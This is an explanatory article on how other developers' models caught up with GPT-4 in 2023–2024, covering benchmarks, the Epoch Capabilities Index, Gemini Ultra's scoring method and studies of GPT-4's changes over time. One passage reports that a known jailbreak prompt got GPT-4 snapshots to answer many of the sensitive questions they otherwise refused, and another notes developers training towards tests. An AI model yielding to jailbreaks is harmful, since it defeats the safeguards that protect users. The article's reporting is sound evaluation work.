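# The 2023–2024 convergence of frontier models at GPT-4-level capability

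## GPT-4 at its release and how its level is measured

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, on 14 March 2023. For roughly a year, it ranked first on an index of general capability maintained by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models. Models from other companies then matched it one after another, and for months none of them was far ahead. Observers disagreed on whether this meant that progress had stopped or only that the other companies had caught up.

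Settling that disagreement requires a fixed point of comparison, because OpenAI sold several snapshots (dated, frozen versions) under the name GPT-4, and their scores differed. The "original GPT-4" is the first snapshot, gpt-4-0314, and a "GPT-4-level" model is one that scores about as well across a broad set of tests. A "frontier model" is one at or near the highest general capability available when it is released. In March 2023, GPT-4 was almost the only model that fit this definition.

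### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains many scores but very little about how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all large language models, and it accepts both text and images as input. OpenAI first pretrained the model to predict the next token (a piece of text, often only part of a word) in a document. The documents came from public sources, such as the internet, and from licensed data, and nearly all of them date from before the end of September 2021. OpenAI then post-trained the model using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer.

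OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the make-up of the training data or the training method, citing competition and safety.

Overall, the exam ability that rivals would have to reproduce was already present in GPT-4 after pretraining. In its report on the model, OpenAI compared scores on the multiple-choice parts of the exams before and after post-training. The averages were 73.7% and 74.0%, though scores on single exams moved by as much as 13 points in either direction. Post-training did make the model markedly better at rejecting popular falsehoods, but it damaged calibration, the match between how confident the model is and how often it is right.

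### Parameters and training compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each token of training text, a computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Hence the usual rule of thumb for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model:

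$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much. OpenAI published no figure, so this is an outsider's reconstruction. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by confidence and, according to its *Changelog*, has defined those labels by 90% confidence intervals since June 2024.

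The parameter count is even less certain. Industry reports in 2023 put it at about 1.8 trillion, but OpenAI has never confirmed this. If all 1.8 trillion parameters worked on every token, the compute estimate would imply about 1.9 trillion tokens of training text. But the same reports describe GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters work on each token. In that case, N in the formula counts only the active parameters. If a sixth of them were active, the same compute would cover about 12 trillion tokens. The total parameter count, even if correct, is therefore a poor guide to how much compute was used in training, and compute is the better basis for comparing GPT-4 with its rivals.

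OpenAI did publish one result about compute. Before the training run had got far, it predicted GPT-4's final loss (its average error in predicting the next token) by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. The company also forecast the pass rate on part of a programming test from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It drew both curves on an axis where GPT-4's compute equals 1, which hid the absolute amount.

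### The scores at release

The report compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model that until then had powered OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

| Test | Task | Conditions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Five solved examples in the prompt | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | No examples | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | Three solved examples | 64.1 | 80.9 |
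| Uniform Bar Exam | US lawyers' licensing exam | Simulated exam, essays included | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| LSAT | US law school admission test | Simulated exam | 149 | 163 |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming | Ten recent contests, ten attempts per problem | 260 | 392 |

GPT-4 scored almost 16 points higher on MMLU than the best language model from any other company, which had reached 70.7% when given a handful of examples. Its results were uneven across tests, though. Its Codeforces rating of 392 was in the bottom 5% of human competitors, it solved 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, and it got the same low grade as GPT-3.5 on two advanced high-school English exams.

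The benchmark scores, including MMLU and HumanEval, come from the model after pretraining, not the product that customers used. The exam scores come from several post-trained versions. OpenAI ran most multiple-choice questions on a snapshot from 1 March 2023 and the written answers on one from 23 February. The table omits GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI also checked its pretraining data for test questions by taking three random 50-character strings from each question and searching for exact matches. By this measure, leaked questions had little effect on the exam results overall, but the method misses paraphrases.

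The bar exam result became the most famous because OpenAI reported that GPT-4's score of 298 placed it among the top 10% of test takers. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, concluded that OpenAI most likely based its figure on a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score lower, with a median of about 264 points against 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and about the 62nd among people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, it is at the 45th or 48th percentile (the paper gives both), and at about the 15th on the essays alone.

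Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half but doubted the grading of the essays. The researchers who reported the original bar exam result rejected the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez has the stronger argument about the ranking, since a percentile among people resitting the exam is a poor guide to how GPT-4 compares with lawyers in general. But the 85-point gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 does not depend on who else took the exam, and even a harsh regrading of the essays would leave most of the gain on the multiple-choice half intact.

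### Fixed benchmarks and votes

MMLU was the fixed benchmark (a set of questions with known answers) that companies quoted most in 2023. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 15,908 four-option questions, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. The prompt holds up to five solved examples, the model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. Random guessing would score 25%. Online crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess. GPT-4 scored 86.4% at its release, close to the top of the scale, so a better model would have only a few points in which to show its advantage.

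GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in late 2023, is harder. It consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists so that a web search would not reveal the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores as 65% for experts in the relevant field and 34% for skilled people from outside it, who spent more than half an hour on average with full web access. GPQA Diamond is the hardest subset, 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared, leaving plenty of room for higher scores. It is less certain that this figure holds for the original GPT-4, because Epoch AI could not obtain GPQA Diamond results for the March 2023 version.

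Top scores on both tests have since approached the maximum. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, reached 93% on MMLU, according to Epoch AI. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45% on 1 September 2026, and the firm no longer runs the test on new models.

A benchmark score also has sampling error because it is based on a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-4, this is 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, which has 14,079 test questions, but 3.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 3.7 on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far on either side of the score, so HumanEval cannot reliably separate two models five points apart. Most evaluations report the score without the error, and *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) criticizes OpenAI's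 report for the same omission.

How a tester runs a benchmark can affect the score more than sampling does. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same questions 16 times and averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. It attributed the gap to different settings but could not say exactly which, because testers often do not publish their prompts. While rivals were catching up with GPT-4, companies announced new models with tables of such scores, in which leads of two or three points were common.

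People can compare models by voting on their answers, which requires no answer key. OpenAI did this on a small scale for GPT-4. It took 5,214 prompts from users, showed human raters one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, unlabeled and in random order, and found that they preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models using the same kind of vote between two anonymous answers. These comparisons use prompts from real users, which is a clear advantage over exam questions, but voters who cannot check an answer may choose the one that merely reads better.

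### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can compare models from GPT-3.5 to those of 2026, because recent models all score near 100% on old tests and GPT-4 would have scored near zero on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing that compares pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Scores from models that took both an easy and a hard benchmark make it possible to place the two on the same scale.

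Each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and each model m gets a capability C. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, connects them to the expected score:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML (slope 0.08), and about 13 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). Given GPT-4's index score, its expected scores are roughly 18% on WeirdML and 2% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models near its own difficulty, but almost useless for distinguishing models at GPT-4's level.

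A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The calculation doesn't use hand-set difficulty ratings, release dates or training compute. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie in the informative middle range, between 10% and 90%.

The fit determines the order of the models and the relative distances between them, but not the scale's zero point or unit. Epoch AI chooses both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one index point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so new results can change a model's score even if that model has not been retested.

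Epoch AI's September 2026 data give the original GPT-4 a score of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Roughly, if the index's assumptions hold, there is a 90% chance that GPT-4's true position lies within that interval. The two anchor models have no intervals because their scores are fixed by definition, and all other models are scored relative to them. GPT-4's interval is almost ten points wide, about half the distance between the anchors, and its upper end just reaches Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

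The interval does not account for every source of error. A single number does not fully describe capability, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models do better on a software benchmark than their overall level predicts and worse on one about images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse. Developers can also train towards well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the underlying paper and supplied two of its authors, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product.

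*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Epoch AI holds that a ten-point step should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. If Lewis is right, claims about how fast capability grew are poorly supported. The objection matters much less for whether a given model ranks above or below GPT-4, because that is a question of order.

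### When a model clearly surpasses GPT-4

A model clearly surpasses GPT-4 when it leads by more than measurement error on several independent tests. Measurement error includes the sampling error of a short benchmark and differences between testers' set-ups, so the fairest comparison uses scores that the same tester obtained in the same way. The ECI includes MMLU and GPQA Diamond, so leads on the index and on MMLU are partly the same evidence. A vote among users or a new set of questions adds more independent evidence.

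Intervals that do not overlap are strong evidence of a real difference between two models on the index itself. Models whose intervals overlap may still differ, because part of the uncertainty is common to both and cancels out in a direct comparison.

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 passes this test easily. On MMLU the lead was 16 points, more than fifty times the standard error of GPT-4's score. On HumanEval it was 19 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 5. Raters who did not know which model had written which answer preferred GPT-4's by more than two to one. On the index, Epoch AI puts the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 113.0. The upper end of its interval is 117.6, three points below the lower end of GPT-4's.

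## March 2023 to January 2024: rival models that fell short of GPT-4

Seven organizations released or announced challengers to GPT-4 between May and December 2023. Most compared their models with GPT-3.5, one another's models or their own earlier versions, and did not claim to have matched GPT-4. Google claimed a lead over GPT-4 in December, but for a model that the public could not yet use.

### PaLM 2, Claude 2 and Llama 2

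In May 2023, Google released the first of these rivals, PaLM 2, the new model behind its chatbot Bard. Google's *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023) described the model as state of the art, with better multilingual, reasoning and coding skills, and did not mention GPT-4. In the accompanying technical report, however, PaLM 2 appeared to beat GPT-4 on some mathematical, translation and reasoning tasks, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Google Unveils PaLM2 to Tackle GPT-4 Effect* (2023). The same article reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, found the new Bard worse than GPT-4 on various informal language tests.

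Later figures support Mollick's impression. Google's technical report on its next model, *Gemini* (2023), says that PaLM 2-L, the largest version of PaLM 2, scored 78.4% on MMLU, eight points below GPT-4. On MATH, a set of competition problems, PaLM 2-L scored 34.4% and GPT-4 scored 52.9%. PaLM 2-L was ahead by about one point on DROP, where the two models had different numbers of solved examples in their prompts, and by 0.2 points on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages.

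Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, released Claude 2 in July. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) compared the model only with its predecessor, Claude 1.3. Its score rose from 56.0% to 71.2% on HumanEval and from 85.2% to 88.0% on GSM8K. The HumanEval score is higher than GPT-4's 67.0%, but the standard error of that difference is about five points, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 before post-training. On MMLU, Claude 2 scored 78.5% even when it reasoned step by step. Fast Company Middle East reported that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called the model "not a step function increase".

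Claude 2.1 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023) advertised an input limit of 200,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 of OpenAI's new GPT-4 Turbo, and half as many false statements as Claude 2.0. False statements fell partly because the model more often expressed uncertainty. Anthropic again offered no comparison with GPT-4.

Meta's Llama 2, also from July 2023, was an open-weight model with up to 70 billion parameters. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Llama 2* that the chat version might be a suitable substitute for closed models, but they acknowledged a large gap between the underlying model and GPT-4. Llama 2 came within about a point of GPT-3.5 on MMLU (68.9% against 70.0%) and GSM8K (56.8% against 57.1%), but scored far lower on HumanEval (29.9% against 48.1%). Touvron and colleagues used GPT-4 as an automatic judge to compare their chat model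 with its competitors because they considered it more capable.

### Falcon 180B and the models of late 2023

In September, the Technology Innovation Institute (2023), a government-backed research center in Abu Dhabi, made the boldest claim for an open-weight model when it announced that its Falcon 180B ranked "just behind" GPT-4 and level with PaLM 2 Large. In *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023) likewise counted Falcon 180B among the three best language models in the world.

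Their own comparison with OpenAI's models shows how far behind "just behind" could be. Falcon beat GPT-3.5 and lost to GPT-4 on all four tests, but its position between the two varied enormously:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Falcon 180B | GPT-4 | Share of the gap that Falcon closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (common sense) | 81.6% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 93% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 85.5% | 89.0% | 95.3% | 36% |
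| ARC Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 87.8% | 96.3% | 23% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 70.0% | 70.6% | 86.4% | 4% |

Falcon could plausibly have been third in the world and still barely better than GPT-3.5 on the broadest of the four tests, because a ranking does not show the size of the gaps between models. Almazrouei and colleagues attributed most of Falcon's gap with GPT-4 to GPT-4's larger training compute, which they put at four to five times Falcon's.

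In November, Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, called its Inflection-2 the second most capable language model in the world. It trained the model with 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The scores in *Gemini* support the claim against PaLM 2-L, which Inflection-2 narrowly beat on MMLU (79.6%), GSM8K and MATH. They support it less well against Claude 2, which scored one point lower on MMLU but almost seven points higher on GSM8K and 25 points higher on HumanEval. Inflection-2 scored 44.5% on HumanEval, below GPT-3.5.

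Elon Musk's company xAI introduced Grok-1 the same month. xAI claimed that the model had overtaken GPT-3.5 but conceded that GPT-4 was better. Grok-1 scored 63.2% on HumanEval, close to GPT-4's score, but only 73.0% on MMLU. Its 23.9% on MATH was ten points below the score Google measured for GPT-3.5.

Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2023, advanced efficiency more than capability. It is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. Mistral AI claimed that it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most standard benchmarks, but did not claim the same about GPT-4.

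### The challengers on one scale

These scores come from different testers and different prompts, so the Epoch Capabilities Index is a better basis for comparison. The September 2026 data from Epoch AI include most of the year's challengers:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Points below GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original) | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
| PaLM 2-L | May 2023 | 114.7 | 106.0–127.1 | 11.5 |
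| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.5 | 113.4–123.8 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 | 12.6 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 111.7 | 103.6–118.6 | 14.5 |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 118.3 | 110.9–120.6 | 7.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 118.0 | 110.8–120.7 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | 116.9 | 110.6–119.7 | 9.3 |

Claude 2 came closest to GPT-4, scoring about halfway between it and the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 113.0. Only Claude 2 and PaLM 2-L have intervals that overlap GPT-4's. PaLM 2-L's interval is 21 points wide, so its overlap reflects the shortage of good data on that model more than its strength.

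The order among the challengers is much less certain. The index places Claude Instant, Anthropic's cheaper model, at 121.1, above both Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. The index supports Mistral AI's claim about Mixtral, which scored five points above the June snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and level with the November one, at 118.2. It has no score for Inflection-2, Grok-1 or Gemini Ultra, the model with the strongest claim to have caught up with GPT-4.

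### Gemini Ultra's two MMLU scores

Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano. According to the paper *Gemini*, Ultra set records on 30 of 32 benchmarks and was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.0%. GPT-4's best-known score was 86.4%, but OpenAI had used a different procedure, under which Ultra scored 83.7%.

OpenAI had used the standard MMLU method, with five solved examples in the prompt and an immediate answer, without written reasoning.

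Google's method, which it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought, takes more steps. The model first writes out 32 separate lines of reasoning for the same question, with some randomness, so that they can reach different answers. A program counts the answers. If the most common one has a large enough share of the 32, it becomes the final answer. If the answers are too scattered, the program ignores all 32 and takes the "greedy" answer, the one the model considers most likely without any written reasoning. In symbols:

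$$\text{final answer} = \begin{cases} a^{*} & \text{if } v(a^{*}) \ge \tau \\ a_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here a* is the most common of the 32 answers, v(a*) is its share, a₀ is the greedy answer and τ is the threshold. Google chose τ separately for each model, using validation questions.

It also ran GPT-4 through the same procedure, and an appendix breaks the results down:

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
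|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, immediate answer | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
| Greedy answer, Google's test | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers with the greedy fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads in the first three rows, though only trivially in the second, and Ultra leads in the last. The reversal comes entirely from the fallback. The third and fourth procedures differ only on questions where the 32 answers were scattered enough to trigger the fallback. Ultra gained five points from the fallback, so its immediate answers to those questions were right more often than its reasoned ones, by a margin of about 700 questions on a test of 14,000. The second and fourth procedures differ only on the remaining questions, where the 32 answers mostly agreed and reasoning gained Ultra six points. Without the fallback,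 written reasoning gained Ultra only one point overall, because the five-point loss on the first group of questions offset most of the six-point gain on the second.

GPT-4 gained about three points from reasoning, but nothing further from the fallback. It had no comparable weakness for the procedure to repair.

Google did publish the unfavorable score beside the favorable one, and its main table also lists GPT-4's result under the new procedure. Letting a model reason before it answers is a reasonable way to measure what it can do, but people didn't use these products by generating 32 chains of reasoning per question, and Google had devised the fallback itself. A lead under only one of four procedures isn't strong evidence that Ultra was the better model. The evidence that Ultra outperformed human experts is weaker still. It exceeded the expert benchmark of 89.8% by a quarter of a point,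 about one standard error, and Hendrycks and colleagues had partly guessed the benchmark figure.

Google's own test of GPT-4 without reasoning, shown in the second row of the table, gave 84.2%, two points less than OpenAI had reported. This gap is nearly as large as the lead in dispute, which is another reason to treat that lead with caution. The gap is unexplained, but Google tested the product through OpenAI's developer interface in November 2023, while OpenAI had tested the model before post-training, and the prompts may also have differed.

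Ultra's other leads on text were mostly small. It scored 53.2% on MATH against GPT-4's 52.9%, and 83.6% against 83.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. On 150 recent problems from American mathematics competitions, it solved 32% and GPT-4 solved 30%, a difference of about three problems. Its lead on HumanEval was larger, at 74.4% to 67.0%, but that comparison was between a post-trained Gemini and GPT-4 before post-training. Ultra's advantage on images was more convincing, as it beat GPT-4's vision version on all eight image benchmarks that Google reported.

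GPT-4 scored well above Ultra on HellaSwag, 95.3% to 87.8%, but this comparison is also flawed. Google found that a hundred extra training steps on web text matching the benchmark's training set raised Ultra's score to 96.0%, in a test with one example in the prompt instead of ten. A little training on the relevant web pages could therefore affect the scores more than any difference between the two models.

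### A claim that outsiders could not test

The public could not use Ultra until February 2024. In December, Google offered only the smaller Gemini Pro, which scored 71.8% on MMLU with five examples, just above GPT-3.5. People who tried Gemini that winter were therefore using a model well below GPT-4, rather than the Ultra model described in headlines.

For two months, nobody outside Google could rerun the benchmarks, test Ultra on new questions or compare its answers with GPT-4's in a blind vote. The published scores make it likely that Google had a roughly GPT-4-level model by December 2023, but they do not show that it was better than GPT-4. Some commentators already saw the thin margins as a sign of diminishing returns.

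### Expectations in January 2024

Ten months after GPT-4's release, no other publicly available model matched it across the full range of tasks. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows language models closely, titled one section of his year-end review "We don't yet know how to build GPT-4". He was surprised that nobody had beaten a model that was almost a year old, and suspected that OpenAI had techniques it had not shared.

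Those who gave a date expected a rival to match GPT-4 in 2024. Google had promised Ultra for early in the year. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, said on French radio in December that the company would release an open model at GPT-4's level during 2024. Both companies had products to promote. Almazrouei and colleagues offered a more sober basis for a forecast, estimating that open models trailed closed ones by about 18 months in training compute and that the gap was not widening. A lag of that length after GPT-4's release implied an open model of similar scale in about September 2024.

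## June 2023 to January 2024: complaints that GPT-4 was getting worse

While other companies were trying to match GPT-4, many of its users became convinced that it was getting worse. If they were right, a rival that matched GPT-4 as it was in late 2023 had not necessarily matched the original.

Complaints had begun by May 2023. In a post on the technology forum Hacker News titled *Is it just me or GPT-4's quality has significantly deteriorated lately?*, a user called behnamoh described GPT-4 as much faster than before, but shallower and more prone to writing faulty code. The post received 947 points. On 3 June, a customer on OpenAI's forum compared the change to a Ferrari turning into an old pickup truck, Futurism reported.

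Both posts came before OpenAI announced a second GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-0613, on 13 June. Its main new feature was function calling, which lets a model produce structured requests to other programs. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explained the switch to developers who used GPT-4 through the API, which lets other software send prompts to a model. From 27 June, requests for "gpt-4" would go to the new snapshot, but developers could keep using the original by requesting gpt-4-0314, an option that people using GPT-4 in ChatGPT did not have.

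In the week after the announcement, developers complained mostly about the new GPT-3.5, according to Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023). One found it much worse in French. By 9 July, the forum user KnowingStop claimed in *Experiencing Decreased Performance with ChatGPT-4* (2023) to have two pieces of evidence that GPT-4's June snapshot was "significantly inferior" to the March one. VentureBeat quoted a paying subscriber who thought GPT-4 had gone from assistant sous-chef to dishwasher.

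Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, replied on 13 July, "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber." According to Business Insider, he said each version was smarter than the last and suggested that heavy users were noticing flaws they had previously missed, but he also asked for examples of decline. His OpenAI colleague Logan Kilpatrick added that models in the API did not change without notice. Willison pointed out in *The API does not just change without us telling you* that this assurance did not cover ChatGPT, which probably received updates more often. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, many of the complaints were about differences between ChatGPT and the API.

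A week later, OpenAI said that most of its metrics had improved in the new versions, but acknowledged that performance on some tasks might have become worse. It also postponed the March snapshot's retirement from September 2023 to June 2024 at the earliest.

### The comparison of the March and June snapshots

In July 2023, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published the first widely read measurements of how GPT-4 had changed. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. Its first version covered four tasks: identifying prime numbers, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles.

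The prime-number result made headlines. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, telling them to think step by step and then answer yes or no. Digital Trends reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% (488 correct answers) in March to 2.4% (12) in June. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose sharply.

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper, mixing composite numbers (those that are not prime) with the primes and adding several tasks. The revised results for GPT-4 are far less uniform:

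| Task | What the percentage measures | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Correct answers | 84% | 51% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | Correct counts | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| 50 easy programming problems | Answers that ran unedited and passed the tests | 52% | 10% |
| 100 sensitive questions | Direct answers | 21% | 5% |
| 1,506 opinion-poll questions | Questions on which it gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% |
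| US medical licensing questions | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that combine several facts | Exact matches with the right answer | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| 467 visual puzzles | Exactly correct grids | about 25% | 27.4% |

Some of the declines were probably intentional. OpenAI did not want GPT-4 to answer the sensitive questions. Even with a well-known "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, the June snapshot answered 31% of them, down from 78% in March.

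The largest gain was partly due to formatting. For questions that combine several facts, the researchers used an existing program that could read the model's replies only in a particular layout. The March snapshot often did not use that layout, so the program could return an error even when GPT-4's answer was right.

### Why the first version was misleading

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims about AI, examined the first version soon after it appeared. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they noticed that all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime. The right answer was always yes, so the test could not distinguish a model that recognizes primes from one that always answers yes.

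Suppose that a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability q. If a share s of the test numbers are prime, its expected accuracy is

$$A = sq + (1-s)(1-q)$$

Suppose a model can't tell prime numbers from composite ones. If every number in the test is prime, its accuracy equals the share of the time it answers "prime". If that share falls from 97.6% to 2.4%, the model appears to lose almost all its ability, even though it could never identify primes. If half the numbers are prime, its accuracy is 50% however often it answers "prime".

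Narayanan and Kapoor tested this explanation with 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite", while GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. The written reasoning didn't help much. In one answer, the March snapshot correctly listed the possible factors of 19,997 and then declared that none of them divided it, without doing any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task.

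The revised test complicates that conclusion. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a shorter workshop version of the study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, also gives 84% for March and 51% for June. The June figure is about what guessing would produce on an equal mix of primes and composites, but the March figure is well above that. The results probably disagree because Narayanan and Kapoor used unusually hard composites. To rule out shortcuts, they chose products of two primes and excluded every number with a factor below 30. About 95% of the composites in their range, 1,000 to 20,000, have such a factor. The revised test included easier numbers, such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3. The March snapshot could apparently recognize many ordinary composites, even if it failed on the hard ones.

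Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the first version of the code test never checked whether the code itself was correct. The June snapshot had begun to put its programs between rows of backticks, which tell a chat window to display text as code. Chen and colleagues sent each answer unedited to LeetCode, the site that had set the problems, and the backticks made the programs invalid. When they removed the extra text for the revised paper, the June snapshot solved 70% of the problems and the March snapshot still solved 52%. With only 50 problems, that 18-point gain is a little less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming, but much stronger evidence that its programming ability had not collapsed.

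### Capability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor based their wider argument on a distinction between capability (what a model can do) and behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pretraining, which takes months and which a company does not repeat for an existing model. Later fine-tuning (a form of post-training) is cheap and frequent, and can bring out a capability or suppress it. Behavior should therefore vary between snapshots while capability stays much the same. OpenAI's exam results fit this account, since post-training had hardly changed GPT-4's average score.

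The code result clearly reflects changed behavior, because deleting a few marks restored the score. The happy-number test also shows changed behavior, but with a more serious effect. The task was to count the happy numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Without a request to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 27% in March and 32% in June. With the request, it scored 83.6% in March but only 35.2% in June, when it usually answered that there was exactly one happy number. GPT-4 may have kept the underlying skill, but asking for step-by-step reasoning no longer elicited it.

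The study therefore provides evidence only that GPT-4 followed some instructions less reliably in June than in March. The programming prompt asked for code only, but the June snapshot added other text. When the researchers asked GPT-4 not to apologize or call itself an AI model, it complied on 74% of the sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. Strict scoring exaggerated one of the changes. Compliance with an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, largely because the June snapshot capitalized the first letter.

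The study does not support the suspicion that OpenAI had deliberately weakened GPT-4 to save computing costs. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that Zaharia had confirmed the researchers were not suggesting this. They also acknowledged that a change in behavior can harm users as much as a loss of capability. For example, a company's software can break when GPT-4 puts three backticks before and after its code, even if the code is correct.

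### The two snapshots on broader measures

In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the June snapshot scores 121.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% interval 116.0 to 124.2), and the original March snapshot of GPT-4 scores 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1). The 4.3-point gap would matter in practice. On a benchmark with WeirdML's gentle slope and a difficulty midway between the two scores, the March snapshot would be expected to score about 54% and the June snapshot about 46%. The gap also affects comparisons with rivals, since Claude 2 was 6.7 points behind the March snapshot but only 2.4 behind the June one.

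The intervals overlap, however, so the index alone does not show that the June snapshot was weaker. The two scores may also depend partly on different tests, because Epoch AI had no GPQA Diamond results for the March version. The index does not measure much of what users complained about, such as shorter explanations or a duller writing style, and it has no score for GPT-4 as people used it in ChatGPT.

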